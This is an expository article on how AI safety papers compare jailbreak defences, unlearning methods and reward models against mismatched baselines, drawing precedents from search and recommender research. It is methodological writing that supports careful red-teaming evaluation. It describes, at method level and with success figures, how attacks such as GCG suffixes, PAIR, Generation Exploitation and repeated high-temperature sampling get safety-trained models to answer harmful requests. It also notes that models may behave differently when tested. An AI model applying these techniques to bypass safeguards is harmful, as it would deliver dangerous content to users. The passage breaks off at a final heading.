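# Mismatched baselines in AI safety research: how papers on jailbreaks, unlearning and reward models compare methods

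## What a claim of improvement compares

Many papers on language model safety propose methods for stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, removing knowledge from a trained model, or teaching a model which of two answers people prefer. Such a paper almost always contains a table in which the new method scores better than earlier or simpler methods, called baselines. The claim of improvement is based on the gap between the new method's score and the baseline's. That gap measures the effect of the method only if the researchers obtained both scores in the same way. Otherwise, some or all of it may come from differences in the underlying model or the grading.

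The worry about baselines predates chatbots. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, took up a complaint that machine learning's publication culture "emphasizes wins". A win here means showing that a new method beats previous ones on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them.

### An invented results table

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Suppose a paper proposes a new defence against jailbreaks and reports the following (fictitious) results.

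| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Input filter | 38% |
| Prompt rewriting | 27% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 19% |
| New defence | 6% |

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer, according to a judge. The judge can be a person, a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model. A lower ASR is better for a defence, so the new defence seems to let through less than a third of what its best rival does.

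Now add the columns that the table left out.

| Defence | Model | Requests | Attempts per request | Judge | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Older chat model, no system prompt | 100 from dataset A | 50 | Keyword rule | The filter's own paper |
| Prompt rewriting | Larger model from another company | 200 from dataset B | 20 | Language model, lenient prompt | A third group's paper |
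| Safety fine-tuning | Newer chat model, no system prompt | 50 from dataset A | 10 | Strict classifier | Authors' rerun, default settings |
| New defence | Newer chat model, safety system prompt | 50 from dataset A | 1 | Strict classifier | Authors' run, after tuning |

The first table doesn't show whether the new defence is the best or the worst of the four. Suppose that the newer model, with its safety system prompt and no defence, already lets only 8% of the attacks through. Then the defence contributed two points of its lead over the input filter, and the other 30 came from the differences listed in the other columns. The first table has no row for the undefended model, which would have been the easiest baseline to run.

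### What has to match

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the ASR of an attack $g$ on a model $f$, for one harmful behaviour $y$, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The attack produces $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The model generates $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in reply to each, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A results table then averages over many behaviours. Nearly every symbol on the right-hand side stands for a choice, and two research groups can easily choose differently. The conditions that have to match are these:

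- The model and its version. The base model is the pretrained or instruction-tuned model from which a method starts, and base models differ in how much they refuse before anyone adds a defence. Commercial models can also change behind an unchanged name.
- The system prompt and the chat template. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation; a chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. A system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests is already a defence of sorts.
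- The dataset, and which part of it. Two papers can name the same benchmark and test on different questions.
- The sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into each answer and how long the answer may run. Mazeika and colleagues fix the length at 512 tokens, because success counts based on keyword matching move with it.
- The attempt budget, meaning the number of responses or model queries a method may use on one request. An attacker with more tries succeeds at least as often.
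- The judge. Its true-positive rate is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, its false-positive rate the share of harmless ones, and both feed directly into the reported ASR.
- The tuning effort, or how many configurations the authors tried for each method before they wrote down its score.

Contamination, or overlap between the training data and the test, can affect every item on this list. It distorts a comparison most when only one of the models has seen the questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual check, which is to search for word sequences that occur in both the training data and the test. Token budgets also matter well beyond jailbreaks. The same book notes that many models score better when they can generate more tokens before answering, but researchers don't commonly control for the total.

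Some benchmarks try to standardise these choices. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) object that existing work computes costs and success rates in incomparable ways, and they supply fixed system prompts, chat templates, decoding parameters and a judge. They deliberately leave the choice of attack open. A static attack is a fixed set of prompts, often written against an undefended model, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the defence under test. A defence that blocks one set of prompts may fail against slight variations, so a static test gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Matched conditions for defences therefore require that each one faces an attacker with the same access and budget who has made a comparable effort to break it, even if the prompts differ.

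### What the scores measure

#### Jailbreaks

Attack success rate (ASR) is the main metric for both jailbreak attacks, which aim to raise it, and defenses, which aim to lower it. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0%, so a low ASR is weak evidence of a good defense without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains 500 harmful strings that an attacker must make the model reproduce exactly and, for a separate task, 500 harmful instructions that the model need only make a reasonable attempt to follow. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. Of the 510, 100 are for tuning and 410 for testing. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 harmless requests on matching topics to check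 for over-refusal. Of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, 18% come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on two of these benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

#### Unlearning

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set. The retain set is the data whose influence should stay. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes the two goals of unlearning as removing the forget set's influence and preserving the model's usefulness elsewhere. Success at one goal means little without the other, since a model that produces only gibberish has forgotten everything. If one method removes more of the forget set's influence and another preserves more ability, ranking them requires either comparing forgetting at an equal level of retained ability or stating a rule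 for combining the two measures.

TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 pairs for each. Because the authors do not exist, researchers first train a model on the whole set and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. To measure forgetting, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased correct answer}}$$

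with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. The ratio is small when the model still favours the truth. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set. Retained ability is a combined score over the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general world facts.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an unlearning benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, with questions about them. Three of its six criteria concern the owner of the data. The model should not reproduce passages, answer questions about them, or reveal that they were in its training data. The other three concern whoever runs the model, and cover performance on retained data and the handling of large forget sets and repeated removal requests. To test whether traces of the data remain, Lee and colleagues compare the unlearned model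 with one retrained without the data. They count a deviation in either direction as a failure, since an abnormally low probability for a text also shows that somebody tampered with the model.

The third benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), tests knowledge that a model picked up in ordinary training. The version published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The aim is to lower accuracy on these questions while keeping scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, unchanged. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, not the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge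 to help an attacker, but they do not take a high score as proof that it could help one.

These are different tasks, and a method that removes 20 invented novelists may not remove virology. Comparisons within TOFU can also be mismatched. *ICCU* (2026), for instance, describes fine-tuning its own base model on the TOFU data, so the starting point of a TOFU experiment can differ from paper to paper. The size of the forget set matters too. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compares six methods on identical forget and retain sets, as a comparison should, but runs its adversarial tests on the smallest split, which has 40 questions. If the score is a simple share of questions, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points.

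#### Reward models

A reward model learns from preference judgements to give a response a numerical score, and developers use those scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. The training data consist of prompts with a chosen and a rejected response. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

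$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Evaluation is simpler still: a pair counts as correct if the chosen response gets the higher score, and accuracy is the share of correct pairs.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of responses covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, where random guessing scores 50%. It also includes older preference test sets, which count at half weight in the final average. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly requires the reward model to find one correct response among four, so random guessing scores 25%. An accuracy of 60% on the four-way questions is therefore further above chance (35 points) than 70% on the pairs (20 points).

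Scores on the same benchmark can also cover different subsets. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, 102 of them in a subset called Ties, where several answers are equally good. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because it does not suit the method, and reserves 100 cases from each of the other five subsets for development. This design is reasonable and the paper states it openly, but the scores come from the remaining 1,263 cases and are not comparable to a RewardBench 2 average over all six subsets.

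WMDP has had a similar problem with versions. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the page that announced the dataset, gives the number of questions as 4,157, nearly 500 more than in the conference paper. Two papers can therefore both report "WMDP accuracy" but measure it on different sets of questions.

### Where a baseline's score comes from

The weakest baseline score is one copied from another paper instead of measured again. Copying is easy, but its only legitimate use is to show what the earlier paper reported. The copied score depends on how that paper set every condition in the list above, including conditions it never reported. For much the same reason, Lambert advises reading the scores in different companies' model announcements with large error bars in mind.

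Authors can instead download the baseline's code and run it with default settings on their own model and data. This removes many of the mismatches at once, but the difference in tuning remains. The defaults suit the original authors' model and task, while the new method has had weeks of adjustment on the task at hand. Mazeika and colleagues call it naive to think that off-the-shelf code is enough for a fair comparison. The same method name can also refer to different code. Dorna and colleagues note that NPO, a common unlearning method, is formulated differently in TOFU and MUSE.

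A baseline tuned as hard as the new method is the strongest kind and takes the most work. In their work on WMDP, Li and colleagues started one rival unlearning method from settings meant for another model, Llama 2, then searched over four learning rates, three training lengths and three weights on forgetting, which makes 36 combinations. They had to adapt another rival method from image classification to text before they could tune it. Whether 36 is enough depends on how many configurations were tried for the new method, so a paper has to report both searches. Tuning also has to use data separate from the test set. HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for this, and its rules forbid tuning on the other 410.

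### What a rerun can show

A controlled rerun is a new measurement of several methods with the same model, data, judge, budget and tuning effort. In the earlier invented table, the new defence had an ASR of 6% and safety fine-tuning 19%, a lead of 13 points. If a controlled rerun gives 7% and 20%, it confirms the claim. If it gives 12% and 15%, the lead has shrunk to three points. If it gives 18% for the new defence and 14% for safety fine-tuning, the result is a reversal, because safety fine-tuning now has the lower ASR.

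The categories are less distinct than their labels suggest. Scores vary from run to run, and a lead smaller than that variation is a tie, whichever method is ahead. A rerun's result also applies only to the conditions tested. A lead that disappears on one model could remain on another, so there is reason to repeat the comparison on several models.

A reversal is different from a collapsed claim. Many safety papers make absolute claims as well as comparative ones, for example that a defence brings ASR close to zero. Such a claim collapses when it fails under a stronger test, whatever happens to the ranking. Suppose an adaptive attack raises the new defence's ASR from 6% to 80% and that of its three rivals to 90% or more. The new defence is still the best of the four, but no one should rely on it. The ranking can also reverse while the absolute claim holds. This happens if a repeat measurement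 finds the same 6% for the new defence, but a rival, measured under the same conditions for the first time, has an ASR of only 3%.

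## How common mismatched comparisons are, and why authors make them

The surveys of jailbreak papers show how often evaluation set-ups differ between papers, but not how often retesting the methods would change their ranking. Better evidence on that comes from older branches of machine learning, where researchers reran whole batches of published methods.

### Surveys of jailbreak papers

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak papers from 2022 onward, all highly cited or published at leading security and AI venues, and recorded the harmful questions and judge each one used. They conclude that most of the field still tests on AdvBench and grades with a keyword rule, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

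An earlier version of the survey covers 35 methods, and its method-by-method list looks more mixed than that. About two-thirds of the papers used AdvBench or part of it and about half used the keyword rule, but fewer than half combined the two. At least seven used only 50 AdvBench questions, and at least seven others wrote their own questions. Many papers used a language model as the grader, ranging from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to GPT-4.

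Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that papers often define a successful attack ambiguously and often don't release the code that computes the attack success rate (ASR). Unless the original team logged its experiments in great detail, nobody can recompute the score under another definition. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't enough.

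Then there is the number of prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list papers that tested on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that authors in many cases document the selection poorly or not at all. Two of the papers on that list come from co-authors of the critique, so this isn't a complaint about careless outsiders. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error on a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is

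$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives the following margins when the true rate is near 50%, where they are widest.

| Prompts | Margin on one ASR | Margin on the gap between two ASRs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | ±22 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 159 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±6 points |

The last column assumes that the two methods were tested on separately drawn prompts, as happens when two papers each pick their own subset. Testing both methods on the same prompts usually narrows the margin. The margins also cover only random sampling error. If one group kept the harder prompts and another kept the clearer ones, the error is larger than the margin, and no formula will capture the extra error.

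Better-funded laboratories have the same problem when they use public data. In a 2024 paper, Guan and colleagues used internal test sets as well as public ones. Beyer and colleagues rechecked the paper's key results and found that they would have been inconclusive at the 5% level with the public datasets alone.

### What a rerun costs, and who pays

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that came with AdvBench, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string step by step, using the target model's gradients to propose replacements. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) and 500 backward passes (gradient computations) per prompt with default settings. Running GCG as a baseline on 100 prompts and five models therefore takes 128 million forward passes before an author tests anything new. PAIR, an attack in which a second language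 model keeps rewriting the request, needs fewer forward passes. It uses up to 60 responses each from the attacking model, the target and the judge, or about 60,000 forward passes per prompt plus the judging. Passes differ in length, so these counts are only a rough guide to computing time.

Authors respond by testing on fewer prompts, which saves them money but raises costs for everyone else. Suppose a group runs GCG on 50 of a benchmark's 200 prompts, saving 150 runs. The next group picks a different 50 and can't reuse the first group's results, so it runs GCG again. Three later groups doing this use up the saving, and with a fourth the field has done more runs than if the first group had run all 200 prompts and published the responses. This assumes that the later groups use the same target model and settings, since otherwise they would have to rerun GCG anyway. Comparing defences can cost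 more, because a fair comparison may require retraining a model for each rival.

Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench provide shared software, which should help, but many authors still write custom code for their attacks. In the experience of Beyer and colleagues, researchers find the shared frameworks inflexible, unreliable or too complicated, and they can't count on anyone to maintain them. Maintenance takes years of work and earns a researcher far less academic credit than a new attack does.

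Huang and colleagues also suspect that authors keep using AdvBench and keyword matching because earlier papers did, and anyone who wants to compare results with those papers has to do the same. An author who switches to a better judge can't compare against the old numbers without the budget to rerun all the earlier methods. This explanation is a guess, as Huang and colleagues say, but it fits the pattern in their list. It also implies that some bad measurement comes from an honest attempt to make results comparable.

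Authors can make mismatched comparisons without acting in bad faith. They keep adjusting their own method until it works, but when a baseline scores poorly on the first try, they have little reason to look for a bug because they were hoping for that result.

### Precedents in retrieval, recommendation and metric learning

Search engine research had this argument in 2009, when *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues) collected the scores that a decade of conference papers had reported on standard collections of documents and queries. A companion workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), reports that the survey covered 108 papers, 87 from one conference and 21 from another, and that these used 83 test collections, all variants of 11 originals. Nearly every paper reported a "before" and an "after" score, and the "after"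 score was typically higher. Yet scores on the main task showed no upward trend across the decade. Terrier, a publicly available search engine, scored 0.248 on one collection (on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking), which beat all but four of the results published since its 2005 release.

The well-known version of this finding is stronger than the data support. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the best-known graphs compare experiments using short queries with a record that systems had commonly set using much longer ones. Readers who took the graphs as proof of zero progress were therefore relying on a mismatched comparison. When the results were re-plotted against the best short-query score, published methods had beaten that score more than once on every collection included, and most had beaten it on two of the collections.

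Kharazmi and colleagues also tested whether weak baselines matter. They applied six techniques for diversifying search results to 71 existing systems of varying quality. A significant gain on a weak system did not reliably predict a gain on a strong one, and some strong systems got worse. Readers therefore can't correct for a weak baseline by reducing the reported gain by a fixed amount.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, went further and reran methods for recommender systems, which suggest films or articles to users. They found 18 papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for the task, asked authors for missing code or data, and waited 30 days for an answer. For each of the seven methods they could reproduce, they kept the original evaluation procedure and the authors' reported settings, then added simple baselines, such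 as recommending whatever similar users liked, and tried 35 configurations of each baseline. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to a simple baseline. The seventh beat all the simple baselines by 10% to 20%, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

Some individual cases are worse than one would expect from the totals. On one dataset, a neural method placed the right item in its top five for 42% of users, while a rule that recommends the most popular items to everyone did so for 54%. The original paper did not compare its method with that rule. Another method, SpectralCF, beat the best simple baseline by 50% on the data split its authors published, but the test half of that split contained an oddly high share of popular items. On new random splits, SpectralCF did about as well as the popularity rule and far worse than the other baselines.

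Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also describe how a weak baseline spreads. Later papers used a 2017 method called neural collaborative filtering as a state-of-the-art baseline, although tuned simple methods outperformed it on one of its own two datasets and a linear model did so on the other. A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), extended the sample and showed that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 methods that were reproducible.

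The clearest case of damage from copied numbers is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers in this field commonly reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low scores for old methods to a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. The same paper also set a key parameter of another old method, the triplet loss, to 1, although the best value is around 0.1. Most later authors cited the low scores instead of running the old methods. Some also started from a better network. A widely cited 2017 paper used one that scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs before any metric learning, while the methods it was compared with had used one that scored 41.1%.

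Musgrave and colleagues then ran 14 methods on one network, with 50 rounds of automatic tuning for each method and ten training runs at the best settings. Accuracy was roughly flat across methods published from 2006 to 2019. The 2006 method had the highest top-match accuracy on the bird photographs, at 68.1%. It trailed the best newer method by almost four points on cars (81.8% against 85.5%) and by three on online products. Newer methods had therefore made some progress, but accuracy had come nowhere near doubling.

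### What carries over to safety research

The same mechanisms operate almost unchanged in AI safety research. A base model that already refuses more is the equivalent of a stronger starting network in metric learning. When a paper tests on 50 jailbreak prompts without explaining how they were chosen, readers should worry that the selection is as odd as SpectralCF's test split. Copying numbers from earlier papers and tuning only one's own method work the same way in every field.

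These failure rates don't carry over to safety research. The six-out-of-seven figure comes from reproducible recommender papers at four conferences, in a field that already had decades-old simple methods to tune. Some areas of safety research have nothing equivalent, so a new method there may be the first that works. The retrieval survey is also a reason for caution, because scores on one of its web search tasks kept rising over the same years, under the same publication habits.

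Safety comparisons also have sources of error that the older fields mostly lacked. A search experiment uses a fixed list of relevant documents, so two groups that run the same system on the same collection should get about the same score. In a jailbreak experiment, a judge decides what counts as a success, and judges disagree. A defence also does worse when somebody tries harder to break it, which isn't true of a recommender. And the target models keep changing, while retrieval researchers could still use a 1998 collection ten years later.

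Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could try 35 configurations of every baseline because nearest-neighbour methods take little compute. GCG takes 256,000 forward passes per prompt, so nobody can casually try 35 configurations of it. This makes weak baselines in safety papers both more likely and easier to excuse.

### The case for tolerating noisy evaluation

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view, which is partly convincing. Large tests would shut out groups without large budgets and slow down everyone else, and a small test is enough when the effect is big. As an example, they cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model reach very high success rates.

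Fifty requests can be enough to refute a claim that a defence brings ASR close to zero. If an attacker succeeds on 45 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The same 50 requests are much weaker evidence that a defence works, because zero successes is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%, even if the attack was as strong as it could be. Fifty requests are also too few to rank two attacks that score 84% and 90%, and gaps of that size are common in results tables.

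A subtler version of the argument is that a small test can stand in for a large one. Beyer and colleagues cite work by Polo and colleagues (2024), in which 100 carefully selected questions approximated models' scores on the full MMLU exam of more than 15,000. Huang and colleagues likewise report that adding more questions to their 200 did little to narrow the uncertainty. Both results concern questions that were selected by a stated procedure and used to test every method, so they don't support letting each paper pick its own subset.

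Defenders of current judging practice say that a perfectly objective definition of a harmful answer may not exist, that researchers keep refining the criteria, and that only automated grading scales. These are good reasons to accept an imperfect judge if it errs about equally on all the methods in the table, but they don't justify comparing scores from two different judges.

The most ambitious defence is that noisy benchmarks cannot be fatal to research, because past research made real progress with them. Image generation advanced very quickly while its researchers relied on metrics that critics had faulted for bias and for disagreeing with human perception. Work by Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) also suggests that improvements in network design found on one dataset often hold up on others.

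That is right about fields as a whole, but it works best where people have another way of noticing failure. Anyone can see that the hands in a generated picture are wrong. A defence that doesn't work looks like one that does until a capable attacker tests it, and an unlearned model gives no outward sign that the knowledge is still recoverable. Rankings also survive errors best when the errors affect every method equally, whereas a copied or untuned baseline distorts only one side of the comparison. That kind of error lasted for years in metric learning, even though the field had public datasets, fixed labels and experiments that needed far less compute than GCG.

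Beyer and colleagues mention another objection, that models may learn to behave differently when they are being tested, in which case effort might be better spent on studying their internal workings than on refining success rates. That may be right, but a paper that proposes a new way of reading a model's internals will also compare it with baselines, and those comparisons can be mismatched too.

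## One attempt against 392: Generation Exploitation and GCG

Generation Exploitation (GE) is a 2023 jailbreak that leaves the harmful request unchanged and instead samples many responses while varying the settings that control how the model picks each token. The paper that introduced GE compared it with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, the paper reported an ASR of 0.89 for GE and 0.31 for GCG. The GCG figure came from the paper's own run, on the same model and with the same judge. However, GE had 392 attempts at each request, while GCG had one.

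Chouldechova and colleagues reconstructed how each score came about. For GCG, the original authors ran 500 optimisation steps per request, added the final string to the request and sampled one response with fixed settings. For GE, they used 49 settings and sampled eight responses with each, which gave GE 392 chances to succeed on each request, compared with one for GCG. A scoring model then picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 responses, and the judge assessed that one.

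### The two target quantities

Write $L(x;\phi)$ for the model's response to prompt $x$ with settings $\phi$, and let the judge $J$ return 1 for a success. For a request $x$ drawn at random from some population of harmful requests, GCG's score estimates

$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}}=P\big[J(L(x+s_{500};\phi_0))=1\big]$$

where $s_{500}$ is the string that GCG has found for that request after 500 steps. GE's score estimates

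$$\alpha_{\text{GE}}=P\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ \max_{k=1,\dots,8} J(L(x;\phi)_k)=1\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of 49 settings and $k$ numbers the eight responses from each. The maximum equals 1 if any of the 392 responses is a success. This second formula simplifies slightly, because it lets the judge pick the best response instead of the scoring model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model lowers the ASR only modestly.

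So $\alpha_{\text{GCG}}$ is the chance that one response is harmful, and $\alpha_{\text{GE}}$ is the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this mismatch to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

Both quantities are worth knowing. Someone who can retry freely and recognise a useful answer needs only one success, so the best-of-392 figure is more realistic for that attacker. But the same attacker could retry with GCG. A matched comparison would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG builds along the way, sample a response to each, and count a success if any response passes. Chouldechova and colleagues propose this test but did not run it. GE's lead over GCG is therefore unsupported, though it could still hold in a matched comparison.

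By a rough estimate, GCG used more compute per request than GE. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes per request for GCG. If a GE response runs to 300 tokens, 392 of them take about 118,000 passes, one for each token. This difference doesn't justify the 0.31, because sampling ten more responses to GCG's finished string would have added only about 1% to its passes.

### How success grows with attempts

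Suppose that each response to a request is harmful with probability $p$, and that the attacker samples $K$ responses independently. One response fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| Success rate per response | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32% |
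| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With GE's 392 attempts per request, a method that fails 99 times out of 100 will almost always succeed at least once. It is much harder to infer the success rate per response from a best-of-392 score. If a request's success rate is the same for every response, a score of 0.89 can come from an average rate as low as 0.6%, when all requests are equally hard. It can also come from an average rate of 89%, if the model always answers 89% of the requests and never answers the others.

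Independence is a reasonable assumption when someone repeatedly sends the same prompt to the same model with fresh randomness. It fails when the model's output is deterministic, since 392 copies of one answer amount to a single attempt. One of GE's 49 settings always picks the most likely token, so the eight responses from that setting should be identical. The assumption also fails for attacks that use each response to write the next prompt.

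The formula also needs $p$ to stay the same, which isn't true across different settings. If setting $\phi$ has success rate $p_\phi$ on a request, the expression for GE becomes

$$1-\prod_{\phi\in\Phi}(1-p_\phi)^8$$

Judge errors accumulate in the same way. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it would find a "success" in 39.5% of requests after 50 harmless responses to each.

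### Why one formula cannot convert a published score

Putting the one-attempt ASR into the formula doesn't give the best-of-392 ASR needed for a matched comparison, because the formula applies to a single request and an ASR is an average over many. Suppose that half of the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The one-attempt ASR is then 1%, from which the formula predicts a best-of-392 ASR of 98%, but the real figure can't exceed 50%.

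In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in jailbreak data on 159 HarmBench requests. On each request, success grew with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. For most models, the average over requests grew much more slowly, because some requests had tiny success rates and kept failing. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the budget.

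Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that success rates vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. An ASR measured with $n$ attempts then predicts the ASR with a larger number $N$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

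Here the Beta distribution's parameter $\alpha$ is small when many requests have success rates close to zero. If $\alpha=0.4$, about 40% of the requests that previously failed still fail after ten times as many attempts.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR after 1,000, for three attacks, two models and two judges. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^N$ gave an average error of 12.0 points. This simpler method is wrong about requests with no successes in the first 100 attempts, because it predicts they will never succeed. A request with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

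The ranking of two attacks can therefore reverse as the number of attempts grows, even with the same model and judge. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals in the request did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial strings. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they led by 93% to 75%.

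### Rerunning Generation Exploitation

To test whether GE's high score was due to its choice of settings or to the number of responses, Chouldechova and colleagues reran it on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, using the 100 harmful requests from the original study. For each request, they sampled 49 responses instead of eight from each of the 49 settings. They also added two higher temperatures, which make the model pick less likely tokens more often. They could then compare 49 attempts with a single setting against one attempt with each of 49 settings.

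On the 13B model, the single-response ASR stayed near 0.2 for most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

The average can stay flat while the best-of-49 figure rises because randomness changes how success is spread over the requests. In an extreme hypothetical case, attacks at a low-randomness setting always succeed on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80, so the ASR is 20% with either one attempt or 49. At a high-randomness setting, attacks succeed one time in five on every request. The single-attempt ASR is again 20%, but nearly every request now has at least one success in 49 attempts. The real change was in the same direction but milder. At higher temperatures, attacks succeeded less often on many requests, while more requests rose from a success rate of practically zero to slightly above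 it.

This partly contradicts the original paper, which concluded that certain settings make a model more vulnerable on a single attempt. For the 13B model, the gain came from combining random settings with many attempts. The 7B model's results fit the original explanation better, since its single-response ASR rose more clearly with temperature.

### Asking again as a baseline

If much of an attack's success comes from making many attempts, the obvious baseline is to send the unchanged request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this with 160 requests from a comparison of 17 attacks on eight models. That comparison had allowed the attacks about 50 attempts per request, but its no-attack baseline used only one response per request, which gave an ASR of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 responses to each unchanged request at temperature 2.0, the ASR was 0.83. The best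 attack in the comparison had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so we can't tell from them whether the best attack beats simple repetition. A slightly stricter or more lenient judge could close or widen the five-point gap, and with 50 responses per request even rare judge errors add up. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to mostly agree, but couldn't check because they didn't have the other study's judge. Scoring both sets of responses with one judge would settle the question. The repetition result does show that 0.31 was far too weak a baseline for attacks with 50 attempts.

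Repetition also works at ordinary temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, the ASR was zero. With 100, it was 50% according to a language-model judge and about 42% in an informal manual check. Under the same judge, none of the eight attacks in the study's main benchmark had exceeded 30% on this model. But those attacks had used between one and 25 responses per request, so ranking them below repetition would repeat the GE mistake, this time in favor of the baseline. Each attack needs its own repetition baseline with the same number of responses.

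A stronger version of this baseline is Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request's text before each attempt. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ten other attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, using the same judge for all of them and allowing at most 100 responses from the target model per request. Best-of-N's success rate averaged 81% across five target models. Seven of the other attacks use a language model to write or refine their prompts, and only one of these had a higher average.

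On GPT-4o, Best-of-N fell below its average, reaching only 55%, while two of the more elaborate attacks, PAIR and TAP, reached 79% and 85%. An author who tested only on Llama models could conclude that elaborate attacks add almost nothing, while tests only on GPT-4o could lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

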